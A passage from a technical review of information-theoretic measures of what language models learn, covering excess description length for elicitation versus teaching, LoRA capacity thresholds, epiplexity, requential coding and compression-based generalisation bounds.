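*Bits That Count* found that a single example is often enough to bring out much of a latent ability. Donoway and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A model that can add may still give a different kind of response from the one the test requires. If it is equally likely to give each of the three, it gives the expected one a third of the time. One example provides the log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits needed to identify the expected kind, and accuracy can rise to nearly 100% even though the example taught the model nothing about addition.

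The gain from training on one example depends partly on the original prompt. A clearer prompt might have raised the score without any training, so a large gain can result from a vague prompt as well as from a well-hidden ability.

### Teaching the skill beforehand

A stronger test is to give the model the relevant ability and see whether the pattern changes. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, researchers taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before measuring EDL on a target task. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task. The curve of EDL against dataset size reversed direction, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

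This is the best evidence that the patterns depend on prior knowledge, because the researchers changed that knowledge themselves. But training a model on multiplication also makes it familiar with digits and short numerical answers, and some of the saving could come from that familiarity. Teaching another copy a different operation in the same notation would show how much.

The result supports the idea that a latent ability has a lower information barrier, but an ability that takes many bits to teach is not always hard to teach in practice. A file of 100,000 bits is only 12.5 kilobytes, and teaching may be easy if suitable examples are freely available. Even a few bits may be hard to obtain if only an expert can provide them.

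As a control, the researchers shuffled the training labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero. Training on shuffled labels takes as much computation as training on the real ones, so EDL does not simply measure computation. The result also suggests that the models had not become badly overconfident, since that would have made EDL strongly negative.

Shuffling the labels cannot show how a model improved its predictions. Suppose the longest option is usually correct in a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model could learn this shortcut from a few examples, and its EDL would be small and falling, as if fine-tuning had brought out knowledge of science. Shuffling would destroy the shortcut along with the real pattern, so EDL would still drop to zero. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL does not distinguish understanding from pattern matching or memorisation. Testing the model on questions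 without the shortcut would help determine whether it had relied on it.

### When small adapters fall behind

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. Each adapted layer has a matrix of weights W, and LoRA adds a correction to it:

W + (a/r) · BA

Here a is a fixed scale, and the only trainable weights are in two narrow matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W.

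An adapter performs worse than full fine-tuning if it is too small for the task. Donoway and colleagues express this limit as EDL per trainable parameter. Adapters did worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicited an existing ability, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it taught a new one. An adapter with a million parameters would therefore reach its limit at about 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and at more than a million bits in teaching.

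The elicitation threshold is too low to be a storage limit. Tan and colleagues found that adapters can store 2 to 3.4 bits of random data per parameter, at least 20 times the elicitation threshold, and the same kind of adapter absorbs over 1 bit per parameter in teaching before it falls behind. A more likely explanation is that an adapter needs a minimum number of parameters to steer the model's outputs, however little information the task requires. For example, if a task needs only 100 bits but the adapter works well only with 5,000 or more parameters, the threshold is 0.02 bits per parameter. Donoway and colleagues attribute the difference between the elicitation and teaching thresholds to how much new structure the model must store, and say that the thresholds' theoretical basis and precise values remain open questions.

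The thresholds probably also depend on which layers the adapter is applied to. Transformers contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Tan and colleagues' adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter in the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 0.53 in its attention layers, although the adapters had almost equal numbers of parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) also found that adapters on attention layers alone underperform.

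That study likewise found that adapters do worse when the dataset is large relative to their capacity, but they learned less efficiently rather than reaching a distinct floor in loss. An adapter that seems to have crossed a threshold after a short training run might therefore catch up at least partly with more training.

### Training a hundred parameters

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited the number of trainable parameters much further. They chose parameters at random and trained only those. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the original model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half of the gap would mean a score of 50%, and recovering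 95% would mean a score of 77%.

A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The relationship held across model families, model sizes and types of task. It also held for reasoning models and when models used more computation to answer.

A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text, no matter how many examples the training set contains. For a complex task, most of the ability must therefore come from the frozen weights. This evidence for elicitation does not depend on EDL. It also fits the low adapter threshold, since a task that needs 100 bits and 10,000 trained parameters has a ratio of 0.01 bits per parameter.

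If a network can do a task after only a small fraction of its parameters are trained, that doesn't prove it already had the ability. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hazan and colleagues, who added adapters to random networks with frozen weights and reached most of the accuracy of training every weight. A random network has no learned abilities to bring out. The absolute number of trained parameters is therefore better evidence than the fraction, and training only 10 to 100 parameters in a random network would be a useful control.

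The 2025 study does not independently confirm the EDL results either, because Elizabeth Donoway is the first author of both that study and the paper that introduced EDL. She also ran the experiments for the companion paper.

### Abilities that are partly present

Many tasks require both old and new knowledge. Suppose a third imaginary model knows 90 of the 100 concepts but needs one example to start using them, and has to learn the other ten. Its EDL per example would match neither pattern. It would fall from about 0.28 bits at ten examples to 0.11 at 50, stay close to that level until about 180, and then fall again.

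The model's loss would drop by 3 bits per label, and 2.7 of those bits would come from concepts it already knew. But its EDL would be about 33 bits, and 30 of those would come from the ten new concepts. Fine-tuning would therefore be 90% elicitation if measured by the drop in loss but about 90% teaching if measured by the bits absorbed, and describing the whole task as only one or the other would hide this difference.

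A model can partly know even a single fact before fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned language models to match medical terms with their identifiers in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms of disease. Models learned a pair faster if they already had some latent knowledge of it, and faster still if that knowledge was strong. The study treats learning a fact as a matter of speed rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

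Codelength can express such differences. A model that gives the correct identifier a probability of 1/4 can encode it in 2 bits, while a model that gives it a probability of 1/1,024 needs 10 bits. Both models might answer wrongly when asked, but the first has much less to learn. Reporting the number of bits for each fact would be more informative here than classifying fine-tuning as either teaching or elicitation.

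### Reinforcement learning and a rival definition

EDL currently applies only to supervised fine-tuning, in which every training example includes the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on biology tasks, so EDL cannot yet measure how much information that training added.

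The amount of information a model stores during fine-tuning may differ considerably between training methods. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO did. It also stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets planted in the training answers. GRPO stored none of them, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets and so was not rewarded for them.

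Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a definition that covers both kinds of training. They ask which responses a model can practically produce within a given budget, for instance of repeated attempts. Making those responses more reliable is elicitation, and bringing new ones within reach is creation. When reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original predictions, the ideal result is

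new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to those predictions. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the model used to be right once in 1,000 attempts, it will now be right 96% of the time. If it used to be right once in a trillion attempts, it will still be right only about once in 45 million. A large gain can therefore come entirely from answers that the model could already produce.

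This definition can disagree with EDL. A model that knows nothing about a person can still guess their birth city correctly from 200 possibilities about once in 200 attempts. Taken literally, the definition would count training on that fact as elicitation, because the answer was within reach. But the fact is new to the model, and storing it takes 7.6 bits, or 76,000 bits for 10,000 people. EDL would include those bits if the test questions are about the same people. Li and Liu describe their concept as a diagnostic aid without a unique estimator, and what counts as within reach depends on the chosen budget.

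Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that it mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The paper reports an exception, in which a model trained with a weaker model's wrong drafts solved more problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics competitions, even when allowed many attempts. It describes this gain both as an expansion of the model's abilities and as an example of bringing out dormant ones. Results on the 2024 competition were different, for reasons the study did not establish.

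Another difficulty is that a model may learn the task from correct answers in the training examples meant to reveal what it already knows. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) avoids this by using reinforcement learning with random rewards, which contain no information about which responses are correct, so any improvement must come from something other than being told the right answers. It measures the best performance a model can reach within a fixed training budget, but a model that fails to improve might still have the ability.

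## How much structure can a limited learner extract from data?

What a network learns from a dataset depends partly on how much computation it can do. Some data looks like noise to any learner without enormous computing power, even though a short program produced it. A pseudorandom generator, for example, can stretch a random 128-bit seed into a string of a million bits. An observer who could try every seed would find the right one and could then describe the string with 128 bits plus the generator's program. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a good generator leaves no practical shortcut, so an observer with realistic computing power needs about a million bits to describe the string, as many as if each bit had been a coin toss.

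The string has roughly 128 bits of both Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, because neither measure limits computation. Finzi and colleagues define two measures that do. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner can extract within a time limit, and time-bounded entropy is the randomness that remains.

### The shortest description within a time limit

For a data source X and a time limit T, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can compute the probability of any possible dataset within that time, and can also generate random datasets with those probabilities. The best program, P*, has the smallest value of

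|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average codelength of the data under its probabilities. This is Rissanen's two-part code with a time limit, and its two parts are the new measures:

epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[−log₂ P*(X)]

Suppose only two programs can model a text of 200 million tokens. Program A is 1 million bits long and leaves 2 bits per token to encode, for a total of 401 million bits. Program B is 10 million bits long and leaves 1.9 bits per token, for a total of 390 million, but it takes 100 times as long to run. For a learner with enough time to run B, the text has an epiplexity of 10 million bits and a time-bounded entropy of 380 million. For a learner with only enough time to run A, the figures are 1 million and 400 million. If the text had fewer than 90 million tokens, B's extra length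 would exceed the bits it saves on encoding the text, so the epiplexity would be 1 million bits for both learners.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either. The definition averages over all the datasets that the source could produce, so storing the details of one of them does not help a program. Epiplexity therefore leaves out memorised information.

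Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data also has almost no epiplexity. Let G be a generator that turns k-bit seeds into n-bit strings, and let ε be the largest advantage that any fast test has in telling its output from coin tosses. For observers whose computing time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the data,

n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c

S(G) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, nε is only 0.001 bits, so practically the whole string counts as random.

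The proof uses the counting argument about short codewords, by which at most one in 2^t truly random strings can have a codelength t or more bits below n. If a fast program compressed the generator's output more often than that, checking the codelength would be a fast way to tell the output from coin tosses, but no fast test can do this for a good generator. The output therefore takes almost n bits on average. A short program that treats all strings as equally likely already gives a total of n + c, so a much longer program would give a larger total.

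The theorem assumes that the observer doesn't know the seed. If the source always produced the same string, a program with the 128-bit seed written into it could reproduce the string quickly. It also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Nobody has proved this, although modern cryptography relies on it.

### Sophistication, an older measure without a time limit

In 1988 Moshe Koppel proposed a measure called sophistication, which separates structure from randomness without limiting the observer's computation. In one version, a string's sophistication is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is typical, meaning that picking it out of the set takes about as many bits as picking out a random member. A string of coin tosses is typical of the set of all strings of its length. That set is easy to describe, so the string's sophistication is low.

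Finzi and colleagues argue that sophistication does not suit real learners, partly because it assumes unlimited computation. Two mixing fluids form intricate patterns, but a learner with unlimited computation might be able to describe them briefly using the laws of motion and a suitable starting state. Also, no one can prove that a particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits, far less than large AI models store.

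Simply adding a time limit to sophistication does not work. Another version of sophistication splits the description of a string into a program and its input, and counts only the program's length. The program must halt on every input. This rules out a general interpreter, which could run any program written in the input and leave nothing to count. With a time limit, however, a timeout can make the interpreter always halt. The interpreter has a fixed length and works for every string, so every string has about the same low sophistication.

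Epiplexity avoids this problem because P must compute the probability of the data within the time limit. To do that, the interpreter would have to search through all the inputs that might have produced the data.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20, so the theory does not guarantee that any source has a large epiplexity. The evidence that real data contains much more structure comes from measurements.

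### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks and describe each one by its training instead of its weights. The time limit covers both repeating the training and using the network to encode the data. A network with N weights needs about 6N operations per training token and 2N per token it encodes. With 160 million weights, 5 billion training tokens and 5 billion tokens to encode, the total is about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. For each time limit, the researchers look for the network size and length of training that give the shortest total description.

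The simplest estimate of the network's description length is the prequential regret, which here is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Regret can include memorised labels as well as generalisable information, but it contains little memorised information if the network sees each example about once, the examples are drawn at random from one source, and the network does not overfit.

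Even then, Finzi and colleagues say the estimate is not rigorous, for two reasons. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it may not be a bound itself. The equality behind it, K(M) = K(M, D) − K(D | M), holds only when computation is unlimited, so a program of the estimated length may exist but take much longer to run than the original training.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that does not depend on the learning process. This is true of the definition, but the estimates depend on the network and training method used. A better method could find a shorter total description of the same data and change the estimate.

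### Requential coding step by step

A prequential code specifies the exact examples that a network trained on, although other examples from the same source would have taught it much the same things. Requential coding saves bits by letting the sender choose examples that are cheap to transmit. It uses two networks. The teacher trains on real data, and only the sender has it. The student starts from weights that both sides know. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, each step goes as follows:

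1. Both sides use a shared random seed to generate the same list of candidate batches from the current student.
2. The sender chooses a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution, and transmits its position in the list.
3. The receiver regenerates the batch at that position.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on the batch. The sender also trains the teacher on more real data.

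At the end, the receiver has the trained student without ever having received the teacher or the real data.

The position takes few bits to send if the student and teacher make similar predictions. If Q stands for the teacher's probabilities and P for the student's, the cost is about

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x) / P(x))

bits, a measure of how far apart the two are, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that a batch is a single letter, and that the student gives A and B a probability of 50% each while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The sender could go down the list, accepting every A but only one B in nine. The accepted letter is then an A nine times as often as a B, as the teacher's probabilities require. The divergence is 0.53 bits. If the teacher also gave 50% to each letter, the sender would accept the first candidate every time and the divergence would be zero. A prequential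 code would still take 1 bit per letter.

Each batch also adds an overhead of at most 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, which is negligible when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the total code length is roughly the sum of the divergences. On a plot of loss against training, this is approximately the area between the student's curve and the teacher's. The simple estimate uses the larger area between the curve and its final loss, as if the teacher had finished learning before the student began. Finzi and colleagues found that the simple estimate was typically several times larger.

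A good teacher model stays only slightly ahead of the student model. Qiu and colleagues keep the two close by averaging the teacher's recent weights, which removes some of the random variation. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student, then train it on real data until its loss returns to its previous level.

Sending a large network this way is impractical because the sender may have to search through about 2^KL candidates for each batch. But researchers who only need the code's length can sample directly from the teacher and add up the KL divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

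### How long the codes are

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. Storing the weights takes 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits each and 400 million bits at 4 bits each. On all three datasets, the prequential code was longer than the 32-bit weights, and the requential code was shorter than the 4-bit weights.

For compute-optimal language models, which train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the requential code takes about 1 bit per parameter. A model with a billion parameters can therefore be described in about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and has absorbed about 0.05 bits from each training token. Morris and colleagues found that language models could store 3.6 bits per parameter, more than three times as much, so these models are well below their capacity. The number of bits per parameter also falls as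 models grow.

Qiu and colleagues found that the larger a model is, the shorter its code when it reaches a given loss. They compared models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, at the smallest model's final loss. Combining up to eight networks had a similar effect. Some of the reduction comes from extra computation, since the sender and receiver both run the larger student during coding. Qiu and colleagues also derive generalisation bounds from these code lengths.

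The method has two limitations as a measure of what a network knows. It encodes the student, which only approximates a network trained on the real data. The code also never gets shorter during training, so it still includes information the student has forgotten.

### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues used simple simulations to show that rules of the same length can produce very different amounts of structure. The simulations were elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule, one of 256 possible, sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after a given starting state, and estimated the epiplexity for 100 million tokens.

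| Rule | New value of each cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

After 48 steps, rule 15 has only shifted the pattern along the row, and a network learns this shift quickly. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks made no progress. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The networks' loss kept falling slowly as they learned more of these regularities.

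A fixed rule cannot create information for an observer with unlimited computing power, because that observer can compute the result from the starting row. But a limited learner has to find shortcuts, and those shortcuts are structure it could not have learned from the starting rows alone.

More computation can reduce epiplexity as well as increase it. In a second experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out the row after every fourth step. The direct method gave the shorter total description at low compute budgets, and its epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows gave the shorter description, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the short rule itself. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data.

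A model may also need to learn things that are not in the program that generated its data. In another experiment, sequences of eight symbols followed randomly chosen probabilities, and the researchers gave the network the probabilities for some symbols but not others. The network learned to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, although the generating program contains no method for estimating them. Epiplexity was higher when the network had only some of the probabilities than when it had all or none of them.

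### The same chess games in two orders

The order of the data can also matter to a limited learner. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, the product is easy to predict, but if the product comes first, the primes are very hard to predict. A learner with unlimited computation would need the same total number of bits to encode the text in either order.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, a chess website, using models with 1 to 160 million weights and up to about 5 billion training tokens. One version of the data gave each game's moves and then its final position, and the other gave the position first. A learner can work out the final position by replaying the moves, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. With enough computation, the position-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference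 disappeared with little computation, where the models probably learned only surface patterns common to both versions.

The researchers then fine-tuned models with 10 million weights on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Both kinds of model solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, a task with nine possible answers.

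Finzi and colleagues conclude that the harder order gave the model a better understanding of the board, which it could reuse. However, each example in the judging task gives a position and then an answer, much like the position-first training data. The other model saw positions only at the end of a game and never had to predict anything from a complete position, which could partly explain its lower accuracy. Training a third model on games with the position in the middle would help separate the two explanations.

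### Text and images

Language models transfer to many tasks that have little to do with their training text, but models trained on images typically transfer less widely. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text contains more learnable structure. With 5 billion tokens of each type of data and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, they found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small greyscale images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

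For larger datasets, they use published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls with model size and data. If the reducible part of the loss falls as (D₀/D)^β with the number of training tokens D, and computation is unlimited, the simple estimate for a dataset of 𝒟 tokens is

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · 𝒟^(1−β)

The table applies this formula to a trillion tokens, using the constants from Finzi and colleagues. Some of the image and video models worked with codes that each stand for a small patch, instead of individual pixels.

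| Data | β | Epiplexity (billions of nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 62 |
| Images as patch codes, two sizes | 0.441, 0.560 | 9.5, 9.6 |
| Video as patch codes | 0.718 | 5.2 |
| Images as pixels, three sizes | 0.399 to 0.820 | 0.9 to 3.5 |

Even for text, the 62 billion nats are only about 3% of the total description. The rest is time-bounded entropy.

The gap between text and images is large, but its size depends on what counts as a token. A text token is often a whole word and a pixel is a single brightness value, so a trillion tokens of each are not comparable amounts of material. Replacing pixels with patch codes raises the estimate for images several times over. The formula also gives high values to data on which loss falls slowly. Loss on text may fall slowly because text contains a lot to learn, or partly because current networks learn from it inefficiently, and the estimate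 does not separate these causes.

### Choosing training data

If epiplexity reflects reusable structure, training a model on data with higher epiplexity should improve its performance on new tasks. Finzi and colleagues found some support for this in an existing method called ADO, which adjusts the mix of training text to favour sources whose loss is falling quickly. For models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a widely used text collection, ADO gave higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling. It also improved results on seven tasks and lowered loss on two other text collections, although its designers had not aimed for any of these improvements.

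Later work weakened this evidence. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained only on general web text, the Pile's largest source, outperformed one trained with ADO. A selection method could therefore look good on the Pile just by choosing more web text. Su and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original epiplexity paper, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested".

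They tested it by training a separate model with 124 million weights on each of the Pile's five largest sources. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tasks, while the overall size of the weights had almost none (0.01). With only five sources, they call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". The type of text is also a likely confounder, because most of the tasks are in everyday English. Web text ranked highest on both epiplexity and accuracy, and scientific papers and code ranked lowest.

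Su and colleagues also built EpiSelect, a method intended to maximise epiplexity during training. When one more token from a source lowers the current loss slightly, the area above that loss grows by the size of the drop multiplied by the number of tokens already seen. The method therefore favours sources where this product is expected to be largest. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks, with standard deviations over three runs, after training on the Common Pile, a more balanced collection.

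| Selection method | 124 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% ± 0.5 | 42.2% ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4% ± 0.2 | 42.8% ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% ± 0.3 | 43.3% ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect and ADO score almost the same for the smaller model. For the larger one, EpiSelect scores half a point higher, a small gain but larger than the variation between runs.

The results for synthetic data are less clear. Su and colleagues trained a text generator to raise the epiplexity of another model's training data, and that model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from the same pretrained generator without this extra training raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from maximising epiplexity. The differences between generators were small compared with the variation between runs.

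### Structure that does not help

Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whatever that structure is about, and does not guarantee performance on a particular task. Suppose someone uses a fixed random table to replace every token in a collection of English text with another. A network trained from scratch on the scrambled text would have practically the same loss curve as one trained on the original, so the estimated epiplexity would be the same. Yet the network trained on scrambled text could not answer a question in ordinary English. The amount of structure can predict performance only when the new task uses the same kind of structure.

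Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, prove a similar point about a score that other researchers use as a quick substitute for epiplexity when training image networks. They construct two sets of features with identical scores, one of which allows perfect classification and the other only guessing. In their experiments on ImageNet, the features that a separate model could predict best were not the most useful for classification. With one training objective, that model removed 83.5% of its prediction error, but classification accuracy was only 3.3%. With another, it removed 18.6% and accuracy was 7.0%. These accuracies are very low, so the experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. Both the proof and the experiments concern the substitute score rather than epiplexity itself.

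## Does absorbing fewer bits mean generalising better?

If the bits a network absorbs are useful structure, absorbing more of them should be better. Learning theory has an older argument for absorbing fewer. A network with a short description cannot have memorised much, so its loss on new examples must be close to its loss on the training examples. The difference between these two losses is the generalisation gap, and a large gap is a sign of overfitting.

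### Why a short description limits the gap

Suppose someone chooses a network before seeing any data and tests it on n random examples, with a loss between 0 and Δ on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average loss on them is more than ε below its expected loss is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). This bound doesn't apply to a trained network's loss on its training examples, because training picks the network from a vast number of candidates for its low loss on those examples, and some candidates will do well on them by luck.

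A code makes up for this by giving each candidate its own allowance for luck. If a code fixed beforehand describes network h in L(h) bits, we allow that network a chance of δ · 2^−L(h) to mislead us. By Kraft's inequality, the allowances for all networks add up to at most δ. Setting Hoeffding's expression equal to the allowance and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every network at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

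expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With error rate as the loss, 50,000 training examples and a δ of 1%, a network that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most 8.4 percentage points, and one that takes 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 26 points. Above about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example, the limit exceeds 100 points and is uninformative.

The bound also implies a minimum number of bits needed to describe a network with a given gap. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes has a gap of 90 points, so a code fixed beforehand would almost certainly need at least 117,000 bits to describe it. This is consistent with the 166,000 bits in the labels.

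The code may use anything except the training examples. For example, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) treats a frozen language model as part of the decoder and counts only the bits of a compressed adapter. Earlier researchers shortened the code by training fewer parameters or rounding the weights, as *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes.

A small gap alone is not enough, so the bound promises good predictions only when the training loss is low too.

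### Information in the weights

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, replace the code length with the mutual information I(S; W) between the training set S and the weights W. This is the average amount that knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the training set. Their bound is

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(S; W) / n)

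where σ limits how widely the loss varies and is 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 bits (693 nats) of information, the expected gap is at most 8.3 percentage points. Mutual information never exceeds the average length of a code for the weights, so this bound can be tighter than one based on a code.

However, I(S; W) depends on how the weights would vary across possible training sets, and one training run supplies only a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. If the weights have unlimited precision, the mutual information can even be infinite. The survey *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) describes I(S; W) as harder to estimate than the information in a network's activations.

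Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, tried to estimate how much information weights hold about the training data by fitting bell curves to the weights of networks trained on five different samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. Identifying one of five equally likely samples takes only 2.3 bits, so such an experiment cannot directly measure the thousands of bits that weights might hold about 15,000 labels. Even an exact value could overstate the problem, because *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that weights may contain information about the training data that the network never uses in its predictions.

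A learner can also absorb a lot of information and still have a small gap. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) gives the example of a learner that estimates the average of random vectors with d coordinates. With m vectors, the gap is at most of order 1/√m, however large d is. But any accurate learner's answer must contain more information about the sample as d grows, so the mutual-information bound is useless when d is large enough, even though the problem is easy.

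*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves more generally that, when a model has many more parameters than training examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true loss for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Taking the algorithm into account helps only partly, because if an algorithm is accurate on certain kinds of data, no bound for that algorithm can be close on all kinds.

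### Guarantees for language models

The simple bound requires independent examples, and the words of a text are not independent. Whole documents are closer to independent, but modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that getting a useful bound with documents as the examples requires compressing a model more than 100-fold, which severely degrades its performance.

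They therefore bound the average loss per token, supposing that someone redraws each token of the training text while leaving the words before it unchanged. The guarantee covers new continuations of old text, not new documents. It has this form:

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding the weights

Here C is the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens, apart from a negligible term. V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The bound applies to a slightly altered model that mixes in a small share of random guessing, so that no token can have an unlimited loss. The √(2C) term is part of what this change adds to the bound.

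In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. Its expected loss is then at most about 1.8 nats above its training loss, which is typically about 2 nats. This guarantee is informative because random guessing would give a loss of almost 11 nats, but 1.8 nats is still far larger than the very small gaps researchers observe in practice.

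The bound was evaluated on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, after each weight was rounded to 4 bits. The largest model was left out because rounding damaged it too much. The bound improved with model size because the loss varied less and rounding did less damage. C stayed the same because every model had 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight.

To test whether larger models contain less information per token, they replaced the rounded weights with the prequential regret. For a model with N weights, the regret was about 600,000 × N^0.5 bits, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. Quadrupling the size of a model and its training set therefore only doubles the estimate. For the Pythia models, the estimate was larger than the total size of the weights at 4 bits each, and the trend suggests it would become smaller somewhere around 20 to 30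 billion weights.

Requential coding gives much shorter descriptions, about 1 bit per weight for Qiu and colleagues' language models. The table shows what different description lengths imply for a model with a billion weights, 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It leaves out the smaller terms for loss variation and rounding.

| Description of the model | Bits per weight | C ln V (nats) | √(2C) (nats) | Sum (nats) |
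|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret, from the fitted trend | 19 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Requential code | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The top row is not a true guarantee, because regret does not provide a code for the model. Requential coding does provide one, but its guarantee covers the student, not a network trained in the ordinary way.

Qiu and colleagues also trained models to predict single characters of web text. With 2 billion characters of training data, their upper limit on loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With 20 training characters per weight, the largest model's generalisation gap was guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats. For a model with 4-bit weights, the same formula would give a limit of at least 1.16 nats, even if rounding the weights did no damage. The number of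 bits per weight fell as a power of model size, so the limit on the gap would shrink towards zero if the trend continued.

These larger models absorbed more bits in total and still had better guarantees, because their training sets grew faster than their descriptions. Repeating the same data has the opposite effect, because the description keeps growing while the number of distinct tokens does not. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the guarantee was best after about one pass. The number of bits absorbed per distinct training example limits the generalisation gap.

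### Regret and overfitting in image classifiers

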